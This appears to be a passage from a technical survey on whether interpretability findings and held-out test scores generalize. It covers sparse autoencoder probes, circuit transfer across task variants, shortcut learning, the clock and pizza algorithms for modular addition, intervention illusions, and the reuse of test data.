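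Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse autoencoder features on 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each question they chose the features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" training examples and fitted a simple classifier to them. They compared this approach with five ordinary methods applied to raw activations. For each question they chose a method by its score on validation data and then measured its performance on a test set.

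With plenty of balanced data, the autoencoder probes scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 questions, and including them slightly lowered the average test score. They gave no consistent advantage when training examples were few, unbalanced or partly mislabelled. Kantamneni and colleagues had earlier used test scores to choose which autoencoders to include, which should have favoured the autoencoders and so makes the negative result more convincing.

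Kantamneni and colleagues then changed the inputs for eight of the questions, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The autoencoder probes often did worse on these inputs than logistic regression on the raw activations. Some probes used features unrelated to the question, but this explains only a little of the failure. One probe had to detect the phrase "living room" using eight features. The most relevant responded to mentions of living rooms, but another responded to scientific equipment. When the researchers kept only the feature that a language model judged most relevant, the AUC on changed inputs rose by 0.024 for this question and 0.052 for a second. The probe for a third question needed all eight features.

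*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) reports a more mixed result for features that indicate whether a model can answer a question. The best features were about 80% accurate on data like those used to find them, compared with 90% for linear probes. A few features matched the linear probe on one dataset of a different kind, and both methods did badly on another. Some features may therefore carry over well, but researchers would have to test them on the new kind of data to learn which ones.

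There is also a mathematical reason to expect probes to fail on new inputs. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) considers networks that represent more concepts than they have neurons, and tests probes on new combinations of familiar concepts. As an invented example, suppose two neurons represent three concepts: A adds (1, 0) to their activations, B adds (0, 1), and C adds (−0.6, 0.8). A linear probe is trained to detect B on inputs that contain a single concept, A and B together, or B and C together. The rule with the widest margin reports B whenever x/2 + y is above 0.75, where x and y are the two activations. When A and C appear together, the activations are (0.4, 0.8) and the sum is 1.0, so the probe reports B even though B is absent.

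| Concepts present | x/2 + y | Probe reports B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | No |
| C | 0.5 | No |
| B | 1 | Yes |
| A and B | 1.5 | Yes |
| B and C | 1.5 | Yes |
| A and C (new) | 1 | Yes, wrongly |

A and C each raise the probe's score a little, so when they appear together the probe mistakes them for B. The probe would still be right on any number of new inputs whose combinations it had already seen. In the paper's toy example, sparse autoencoders also failed on a new combination, even when trained with the correct concepts. Sparse coding, which works out a small set of active concepts separately for each input, succeeded.

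### How researchers find and score circuits

A circuit is a part of a network's computation said to produce one behaviour. A standard example of such a behaviour is completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Researchers pair each such prompt with a corrupted copy that replaces the second "John" with a random name, so the prompt no longer indicates that the answer is Mary. For each connection between components, they estimate how much the answer would change if the connection carried its signal from the corrupted copy. They average these estimates over the discovery set and keep the highest-ranking connections, perhaps 5% of the total, as the circuit.

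To check the circuit, they run the original prompts with all other connections fixed at their corrupted values. Faithfulness is the share of the network's behaviour that survives:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the average lead of the right answer over the wrong one, measured in logits. G is the full network, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the network with every connection corrupted. If the lead for "Mary" is 4.0 in the full network, 0.5 in the corrupted one and 3.3 in the circuit, the faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5), or 0.8. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit's lead is larger than the full network's.

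Researchers use the discovery prompts to choose which connections to keep in a circuit, so they should score the circuit on new prompts. But testing it on new prompts from the same template doesn't show whether it works for the task in general.

### Circuits on other versions of the same task

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the kind of names while keeping the task the same. Each variant had 600 prompts for discovery and 200 held-out prompts for testing. For each variant, they found a circuit, kept the top 5% of connections, and tested it on the held-out prompts of related variants. The networks were GPT-2 Small and versions of Llama and Qwen with about eight and seven billion weights, respectively.

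Rai and colleagues counted a circuit as failing to transfer if its score on the new variant was below that of the variant's own circuit by more than a margin for chance variation. To set the margin, they repeatedly drew two random resamples of a variant's test prompts and scored the same circuit on both. The margin was the difference in scores that only 5% of these comparisons exceeded, typically about 0.06.

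| Task | Both circuits transfer | One transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient (Mary and John) | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding which object is in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total of 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Both circuits worked on both variants in fewer than a third of the pairs. The largest reported failure was in Qwen, on prompts that list eight objects in eight boxes and ask about one. A circuit found on questions about the first box scored 0.80 on held-out questions about that box but 0.27 on questions about the eighth, so it passed an ordinary held-out test and failed when the question moved to the end of the list. Rai and colleagues describe this as a fall from 0.93, but their detailed results give 0.93 as the score of the circuit found on questions about the eighth box.

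In four of the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the task was to name the recipient. Three of these four involved replacing "Mary" and "John" with "Person X" and "Person Y", and the circuits did not transfer across that change in any of the three networks. Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs as their strongest evidence that one task can involve different mechanisms. Some of the shortfalls are small, however. In one direction, a circuit scored 0.92 and the variant's own circuit scored 0.98, a gap just outside the margin of 0.053. The margin also accounts only for chance variation in the test prompts. A different discovery set would have produced a somewhat different circuit, since circuits found on separate halves of the same variant share only about 73% of their connections.

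The counts may also overstate how well the circuits transfer, because a circuit failed only if it fell short, not if it overshot. The circuit for the fourth box scored 1.35 on questions about the first, exaggerating the network's preference by 35%. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, propose a score that treats overshooting and undershooting alike. It is one minus the distance from perfect faithfulness, with a minimum of zero. On that scale 1.35 becomes 0.65, which is below the 0.80 of the first box's own circuit.

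Rai and colleagues also found circuits on deliberate mixtures of two tasks. In Llama, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task, and the box-task circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of both scored 0.92 on held-out addition prompts, the same as the addition circuit. On the box task it scored 0.70, while that task's own circuit scored 0.60. All but 2% of its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. A researcher who treated the mixture as one task would have seen its circuit pass on held-out prompts and reported one mechanism.

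One proposed remedy is to group prompts that depend on similar connections before looking for circuits. This completely separated the tasks that had been mixed together. In seven pairs of variants, neither variant's circuit transferred to the other. Grouping by connections produced circuits that clearly covered different variants in four of these pairs, compared with two for random grouping. It did not consistently beat random grouping on the other pairs, so its groups are mostly hypotheses that still need testing on further prompts.

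### Three sources of variation

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, ask why circuits for the same task differ so much. One reason is that drawing a new set of a thousand prompts from the same templates changes the circuit. A better way of scoring connections made the circuits more stable.

Rephrasing the input had a larger effect. Wu and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small chooses a singular or plural verb after phrases such as "The books on the table". They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. In one case, they used a circuit from one sentence to push the network towards plural verbs in another, but the network favoured singular verbs instead. Networks trained to use few connections also had different circuits for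 different templates.

How far a circuit extends seems to depend on the task. In transfer tests by Rai and colleagues, circuits for continuing a sequence worked on every variant tried, but those for naming a recipient mostly did not. Such tests are more direct than comparing connections, because circuits that share few connections can still work on each other's inputs. Wu and colleagues suggest that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase it in endless ways, but that goes further than the evidence.

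Wu and colleagues consider the third source of variation, between single prompts, largely harmless. As they enlarged the circuit for one sentence, the error (0 is perfect) rose from 0.27 to about 80. The full network barely distinguished the right verb from the wrong one on that sentence, so the denominator of the faithfulness formula was close to zero and a small difference produced a huge error. Rai and colleagues had to drop one pair of variants for a similar reason. A very bad score on one input may therefore reflect the formula rather than the circuit, and researchers should check the denominator before counting the score as a failure.

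### Simplified copies of a network

Researchers often simplify a network's internal activity before interpreting it, for instance by keeping only the few directions in which it varies most, and then treat the simplified version as a stand-in for the original. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) ran networks simplified in this way and compared their answers with those of the original networks.

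Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten levels deep, where the network has to close each bracket with the right type. In one simplification, they used 1,000 training strings to find the main directions of the vectors that determine which earlier bracket the network attends to, and discarded the rest. With four of the 32 dimensions left, the simplified copy gave nearly the same answers as the original on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training. On strings with new patterns, the original was still almost perfect but the copy often disagreed with it, so anyone relying on the copy would have underestimated how well the network handles new patterns.

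Another simplification made the network attend only to the bracket it ranked highest. This simplification did not depend on any sample of data, and the simplified network also matched the original on new patterns. But on strings nested more than ten levels deep, it did slightly better than the original, so a researcher relying on it would have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting.

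Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified copies matched the originals less closely on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but they matched as closely on deeply nested Java as on ordinary Java. The gap was wider for predictions that need exact copying, such as repeating a variable's name. Simplifying one component left 75% of those predictions unchanged in Java and as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. The networks were still small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger gaps.

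### Explanations meant only for the inputs studied

A researcher can reply that an explanation was meant to cover only the inputs it was found on. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes research that describes a single case from research that uses a sample to learn about a wider population. Trott asks whether findings in one model apply to others, but the distinction works for inputs too. "On text from Quora, BERT's neuron 221 responds to questions about songs" is a reasonable claim, and the neuron's behavior on sentences from Wikipedia doesn't refute it. Bolukbasi and colleagues allow for such cases, which they call dataset-level concepts.

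The narrower claim still goes beyond the ten sentences it was based on, because it implies that the neuron will respond to song questions the researcher has not read, and less to other questions. A researcher can check both predictions on new Quora questions chosen without regard to the neuron's activation. The label should also do better than labels written in the same way for random directions, since annotators found patterns in random directions just as often.

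Before the test, the researcher also has to state which inputs the claim covers, in terms that someone else could apply, such as "questions from Quora" or "prompts about the first of eight boxes". "Prompts that use this circuit" is a usable limit only if someone can recognise those prompts without first checking whether the circuit works on them. Otherwise the researcher can exclude every failure as outside the claim. A circuit that covers only one template gives no grounds for predicting what the network will do with another.

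Wu and Barez study the narrowest case, an explanation of a network's answer to a single prompt. On multiple-choice exam questions, they found circuits with 1.3% of the network's connections that recovered about 60% of its behaviour on average. Other prompts cannot refute such an explanation, but it still needs a fair baseline. Because their method tries several candidate circuits and keeps the best, that baseline is the best of equally many random circuits of the same size. A standard method without this search needed about 26% of the connections before it beat a random choice on a set of astronomy questions. Wu and Barez also found a prompt on which the circuit discovered from the prompt itself failed, while circuits discovered from paraphrases succeeded, so even a single prompt can be a poor guide to its own mechanism. Researchers can test a circuit further by corrupting the prompt in ways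 not used in the search and checking whether the circuit's answer changes as the network's does.

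## Does success on held-out data show which mechanism is at work?

Success on held-out data usually doesn't show which mechanism is at work. A network can pass a held-out test by relying on a feature that merely correlates with the right answer, as long as the correlation also holds in the test data. Even two networks that are right on every possible input can work differently inside.

### Shortcuts

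A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the available data but is not what the researcher wants the network to detect. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous.

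Suppose that half the lesions in a collection of photographs are cancers, and that doctors inked 95% of the cancers and 5% of the harmless lesions. The rule "ink means cancer" is right for 95% of the training photographs and about 95% of any held-out photographs from the same collection. Testing on more of these photographs only makes the accuracy estimate more precise. At a clinic that takes its photographs before anyone draws on the skin, the same rule classifies every lesion as harmless, including all the cancers.

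McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed how much a shortcut can vary between networks with the same held-out score. They trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All the copies started from the same BERT weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier that gives the final answer. On 9,815 held-out examples, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.4 points for a test of that size, so the scores were no good reason to prefer one copy to another.

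A model can take a shortcut in this task by answering "implies" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. McCoy and colleagues tested for this with sentence pairs on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on pairs like this, but the copies ranged from 0%, answering "implies" every time, to 66.2%. The copies performed similarly on most other kinds of test sentence.

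*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later researchers also found a difference in the weights, with the copies that handled such sentences relatively well and those that failed lying in separate basins (regions of low loss with higher loss between them).

### Underspecified training

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks with about the same held-out score. This becomes a problem when those networks behave differently on other kinds of data. They distinguish this from cases like the ink. The doctors who drew the ink may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so using the ink raises the score, and every well-trained copy will probably use it. But when a shortcut and a sound rule score equally well, which one a copy learns depends on chance. Researchers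 can tell the two cases apart by training several copies and testing them on changed inputs. If the copies all fail in the same way, the shortcut probably raises the score on the training data. If their scores vary widely, the procedure is underspecified.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image network ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes all the random choices in training. They tested the copies on ordinary and altered ImageNet photographs.

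| Photographs | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation between copies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| Brightness changed | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Contrast changed | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 |

The copies' scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on altered ones. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten copies of a network that detects eye disease caused by diabetes. In the two copies they compared in detail, the predicted probabilities matched the real rates of disease about equally well for four familiar types of camera. The two copies diverged on a fifth type, which was absent from the training data.

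BERT and ResNet-50 are old networks. These experiments show that networks with equal held-out scores can use different rules, but not how often today's much larger language models rely on such shortcuts.

### A simulated fish

In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) used a current language model to look for mechanisms, and the programs it wrote took shortcuts too. They studied a simulated zebrafish larva that watches moving stripes and swims. Because they knew every connection in its artificial brain, they could check a proposed mechanism against the truth, which nobody can yet do with a real fish.

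The language model wrote and revised hundreds of programs to predict the activity of 36 units in this brain, and the search favoured those with low validation error. The training, validation and ordinary test data came from three patterns of stripes. Lueckmann and colleagues held back a fourth pattern entirely. The best program's error on held-out recordings from the first three patterns was almost ten times smaller than that of standard forecasting methods, but its predictions became much worse on the fourth.

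The program had the wrong mechanism. In the simulated brain, one group of cells responds to signals from an earlier group. The program made little use of those signals and predicted the later group's activity from that group's own past activity.

Lueckmann and colleagues then ran a second search in which the language model also received a wiring diagram showing which connections exist, but not their strengths or whether they excite or inhibit. The best program from this search did far better on the fourth pattern. It also recovered which connections excite and which inhibit, along with their relative strengths, and its error in describing the connections was more than 30 times smaller. The diagram explains part of this success, because it showed that the later cells do not connect to one another, which ruled out the first program's main mistake. But the program had to infer the signs and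 strengths from the data.

The right mechanism can also fail a held-out test. When Lueckmann and colleagues ran the true circuit without its visual input, its predictions were worse than assuming that activity would stay at its average level. The circuit depends on what the fish sees, and its activity dies away without that input.

The fourth pattern of stripes exposed the wrong mechanism, as supporters of the prediction view would expect. But the experiment used only one new pattern, in a simulation without noise or hidden cells, so it doesn't show how wide a range of new cases is needed in general.

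### The clock and the pizza

Trained networks, like the two small circuits that Geiger and colleagues compared, can reach the same answers by different steps. Comparing their answers would not reveal the difference, whichever inputs were tested. The best-known example is modular addition, the task on which Nanda and colleagues studied grokking. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. Some networks seemed to use the "clock" method that Nanda and colleagues had described, and others a different method, the "pizza". Both kinds of network got 100% of held-out sums right.

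Both methods place the numbers around a circle, and their difference can be seen on a clock face, where addition is modulo 12. The clock method adds the two angles. The pizza method finds the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers. For 2 and 4, the midpoint lies in the direction of 3, as it does for 1 and 5. The numbers 8 and 10 also add up to 6 on a clock face, but their midpoint lies in the direction of 9, opposite 3. Every pair that adds up to 6 therefore has its midpoint on the line from 3 to 9. Each of the other answers has its own line, so the network can determine the answer from which line the midpoint is on.

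The pizza method is weak on pairs of numbers that lie opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 0 and 6 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, but the first pair adds up to 6 and the second to 8.

In the notation used earlier for the clock, where w sets the frequency, the score for a possible answer c is

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

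The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The table gives the score of the right answer for four pairs that add up to 6 on a clock face.

| Pair | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 1 and 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 6 | 1 | 0 |

With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite on a circle. The networks also use several circles, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while a clock network with three circles was 100% accurate.

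The methods also need different operations. The clock has to multiply numbers that depend on the two inputs, which a transformer's attention can do. The pizza only has to double an angle, because the midpoint's direction is half the angle of the sum. It can do this with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is always within 0.17 of cos 2t, and ordinary hidden units compute absolute values easily.

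Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to distinguish the pizza method from the clock method. The first, distance irrelevance, is the average spread of the right answers' scores among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the spread of those scores over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the score depends almost entirely on the difference, as in the pizza method. It was 0.17 for their main pizza network and 0.85 for their main clock network. The second, gradient symmetricity, compares the effect of slightly changing the first number's position with the effect of slightly changing the second's. A pizza network uses only the sum of the two positions, so the effects should match. Their similarity was 99.4% in the pizza network and 33.4% in the clock network.

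Zhong and colleagues could switch networks between the two methods by adjusting how much the networks used learned attention instead of weighting both inputs equally. More learned attention favoured the clock. But only 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. The rest also scored 100%, using methods that the researchers left mostly unexplained.

### One algorithm or two?

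Other researchers dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both networks, the signals entering the hidden units after attention formed the same filled disc of midpoints for each frequency, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of their variation. Hundreds of newly trained networks of the two kinds also looked nearly the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that both kinds use one algorithm, and that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise finds one abstract algorithm in both, despite "low level differences".

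Both sets of measurements can be right, because Zhong and colleagues mainly compared output scores, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared signals at an earlier stage. Whether the networks use two algorithms or two versions of one depends on which differences count. But if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right about the earlier stage, the clock account was wrong about an intermediate step in a much-studied type of network, even though its formula fitted the outputs well. Held-out accuracy can't help settle this, because it is 100% either way.

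### When researchers can check every input

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations fit a network small enough for them to check nearly everything about it. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, and XOR has only four possible inputs.

A network can compute XOR from simpler steps in several ways. One is "at least one input is 1, but not both". Another is "the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse". An explanation must identify which steps the network uses and which units carry them out.

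Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits. They ran each possible part of the network with everything else removed, and found 85 parts that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they listed every way of reading its units as logical steps that agreed with the units' activity, and found about 536 readings on average. One unit can have several readings. For example, if a unit outputs the sum of the two inputs, its value is 0, 1 or 2. If we count any value above 0.5 as "yes", the unit detects whether at least one input is 1. If we count only values above 1.5, it detects whether both are.

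They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for units that could carry out each algorithm's steps. They tested these choices by intervention, replacing the chosen units' activity with activity from another input and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 ways of assigning steps to units that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm. So neither testing every input nor this kind of intervention could single out one explanation.

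Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had fewer units for each task. They also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

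Some of this variety is harmless. If either of two units can do the same job, one circuit can include the first and another the second, yet both implement the same algorithm. Méloux and colleagues count such circuits as incompatible because they place the algorithm in different parts of the network. But the two algorithms for XOR describe different intermediate steps in the network's computation.

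Testing on unusual inputs does not always show which of several equally accurate circuits best matches the network. In a similar XOR experiment from 2026, the two leading circuits gave the right answer on all four ordinary inputs, and both remained close to the full network when the inputs were noisy or much larger than in training, such as (0, 10) instead of (0, 1). In a second network, trained without noise, the unusual inputs did separate the candidates, but one circuit did better with noise and another with large inputs.

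### What interventions add, and where they mislead

Interventions did better in that experiment. For each circuit, the experimenters set units inside it to various values within their normal range, made the same changes in the full network, and compared the effects on output. One circuit matched the full network slightly more closely than the other. The result depended on how far the values were from normal, and extreme values were less useful. When the experimenters set units inside a circuit to extreme values, most circuits passed, because the units' responses level off at high values. Every circuit failed when they made extreme changes to units outside it, because those changes affected the full network's answers even though the circuit's account implied that those units didn't matter.

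An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. Researchers often intervene on a direction, a weighted combination of many units, and use training to search for one that changes the output as they want. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this search can find a direction the network doesn't normally use.

Their point is clearest in a toy network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units:

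h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The network copies its input through h₃. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden units are (1, 0, 1). A researcher swaps in activity from a run with input 5, where the units are (5, 0, 5), but only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. h₁ is 4 higher in the second run and h₂ is the same, so the swap raises each by the average difference, 2. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

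An actual input of 5 would have produced the same output. The researcher might conclude that the network carries x in h₁ and h₂, when neither affects the output in an ordinary run. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They report finding it in language models, both when the models complete a sentence with "Mary" or "John" and when they recall facts, and they expect it to be common.

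Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" because they think such directions reflect how a network actually spreads information over its units. They also object to the test for an illusion. The test splits a direction into a part that affects the next layer and a part that does not, then repeats the swap with only the first part. If the effect is much smaller, the direction counts as an illusion. Wu and colleagues apply this test to h₃, the unit that does the copying. The output moves from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test wrongly classes the true path as an illusion. One can add that the same calculation gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, which therefore looks better than the true one. If the first part is stretched to the length of the original direction before the swap, both outputs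 are 5, and the test still does not distinguish the true path from the misleading one.

Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from language models. In the task with names, the swaps in the disputed layers produced the predicted answer at most 4.2% of the time, although the model itself was right 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had relied instead on how much the swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, which can fall a lot without changing the answer. In the task with facts, they had searched for each direction using a single pair of facts and judged it on the same pair, which is the discovery-set problem with an intervention in place of a label. Wu and colleagues expect that many directions could produce one chosen answer, and say that researchers should find a direction using many examples and test it on different ones.

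Both groups accept that a swap can change the output through units that are normally inactive. Such a swap is enough for someone who only wants to control the network, but not for a claim about how the network normally works. There is no simple way to screen out the misleading swaps. Rejecting any swap that produces activity the network never shows by itself would exclude (3, 2, 1), but it would also exclude (1, 0, 5), the result of swapping only h₃.

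In the toy network, a cruder intervention gives the right answer. Setting h₁ and h₂ to zero changes none of the outputs, while setting h₃ to zero makes every output 0. This is less reliable in a real network because other components may compensate. Makelov and colleagues also describe a direction they consider genuine, in the main channel that carries information between a language model's layers. They support it with its effect on the output and with several further experiments on how the model produces and uses that information.

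### What each test can exclude

The table ranks the tests by how much they can reveal about a network's internal steps, from least to most.

| Test | What it can exclude | What can survive it |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from the same source | Lookup tables and chance matches | Shortcuts that work in that source, such as the ink |
| New kinds of input | Shortcuts that fail on those inputs | Shortcuts that still work there |
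| Every possible input | Any mechanism that ever gives a different answer | Mechanisms with identical answers, such as the clock and the pizza |
| An internal measurement on which the rivals disagree | Rivals that predict a different value | Rivals that differ only at another stage |
| Interventions on new inputs | Units whose activity accompanies the answer without affecting it | Duplicate units, and different algorithms that fit the same network |

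A test lower in the table doesn't replace the ones above it. Suppose a researcher sets one unit in the skin-lesion network to zero on new photographs from the clinic that uses ink, and the network's answer changes from "cancer" to "harmless" almost every time. This shows that the unit affects the diagnosis, but the researcher still needs photographs without ink to find out whether the unit detects cancer.

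## Does held-out data stay unseen?

Held-out data often doesn't stay unseen. Researchers test many models on the same examples, make mistakes that let test data influence training, and train language models on web text that contains the test questions. On public benchmarks, repeated testing has done less harm than statisticians feared. The other two problems look more serious, because correcting the mistakes has overturned published findings and some recent language models can recite much of a test set.

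### The best of a thousand models

For one network and 1,000 test examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of 4.3 points. A researcher who compares m networks needs a margin that holds for all of them at once. The probability that at least one score is off by more than e is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. With n test examples,

P(at least one measured error is off by more than e) ≤ 2m exp(−2ne²)

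For 95% confidence, this gives e = √(ln(40m) / (2n)).

| Networks compared | Margin with 1,000 examples (points) | Margin with 10,000 examples (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.4 | 3.0 |

The margin grows slowly because m is inside a logarithm. It covers whichever network the researcher picks, including the one with the best score.

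The formula assumes that all m networks existed before anyone saw a test score. In practice, researchers look at a score, change the network and test again. Duda and Hart called this "training on the testing data" in their 1973 textbook, which Barocas and colleagues quote. This practice can inflate scores far more than picking the best network from a fixed list.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and a researcher submits 1,000 lists of random guesses. The best list will score about 55%, which is within the 7.3-point margin. But the researcher can then flip every answer in the lists that scored below 50% and take a majority vote across all the lists for each label. The vote will score about 79% on the test set but only 50% on new examples. After the flips, each list is right about 51.3% of the time on the test labels, and the vote combines a thousand of these small advantages.

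To cover such cases, the union bound has to count every network the researcher might have built in response to the scores. A score on 1,000 examples can take 1,001 values, so there are 1,001¹⁰ possible sequences of ten scores, and each could lead to a different eleventh network. The margin that covers all these networks is 19 points.

Someone testing an explanation of a network can learn far more than its score by looking at the inputs on which it failed, and can then amend the explanation to fit them.

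### Holdouts designed for reuse

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) describes a "reusable holdout", which limits what researchers can learn from held-out data. The researchers never see these data. A program called Thresholdout, which has access to both the training set and the held-out set, answers their questions, such as "How often is this rule right?"

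1. The program works out the answer on each set.

2. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, which the program varies slightly at random, it returns the answer from the training set.

3. Otherwise it returns the held-out answer with some random noise added, and subtracts one from a budget of B such answers. When the budget runs out, the program stops.

Suppose the threshold is 5 points. If a rule is right on 94% of the training examples and 93% of the held-out ones, the program returns 94%. The best of the 1,000 useless features described earlier would be right on about 73% of the training examples and 50% of the held-out ones. The program would return something near 50%, and the researcher would have used up one answer.

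The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group while revealing almost nothing about any one member. Replacing one of the n held-out examples changes the probability of any series of answers by a factor of at most e^(2B/(σn)), where B is the budget and σ sets the size of the noise. With 10,000 examples, a σ of 0.02 and a budget of ten, the factor is about 1.1. A researcher who learns so little about each example can hardly overfit a model to the held-out set. Questions on which the two sets agree use none of the budget, so the researcher can ask many of them.

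Thresholdout is less useful for comparing networks that fit their training data perfectly. If a network has 100% training accuracy and 86% test accuracy, the gap exceeds the threshold every time, so a few comparisons would exhaust the budget. Thresholdout should work better for testing explanations of a trained network, because a good explanation scores about the same on the discovery set as on held-out inputs.

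Blum and Hardt proposed a simpler scheme for public rankings in *The Ladder* (2015). It announces a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. The researcher with the random guesses would learn almost nothing, since very few of the lists would set a new record. Barocas and colleagues note that the announced best score provably stays accurate. But *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that allows severe overfitting when the test set is small.

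### New test sets for old benchmarks

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, divides each test set in two. Competitors see their scores on the public part during the competition, and the private part decides the final ranking. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team that led the public ranking in a competition to detect the Higgs boson had tuned its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth.

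If this were typical, years of progress on public benchmarks might be an illusion. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked by building new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They took images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

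| Benchmark and network | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-10, a VGG network | 93.0 | 84.9 |
| CIFAR-10, a method older than modern image networks | 85.6 | 73.1 |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9 | 72.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 |

Every model did worse on the new images, but their order hardly changed. The later models' lead over earlier ones grew, when it should have shrunk if they had improved mainly by adapting to the old test set. On CIFAR-10, percentage accuracy on the new images was roughly 1.69 times accuracy on the old ones, minus 72.7, so two models with 90% and 95% on the old images would get about 79% and 88% on the new ones.

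Recht and colleagues think accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder. For ImageNet, they paid workers to judge whether each candidate image showed the named object. When they chose images that an average of 73% of workers accepted, close to the 71% for the original images, accuracy fell by 11.8 points. With images that an average of 85% accepted, it fell by 3.2 points, and with images that an average of 93% accepted, it rose by 2.1. Small choices in collecting images can therefore change accuracy by about 14 points, even if nobody reuses a test set.

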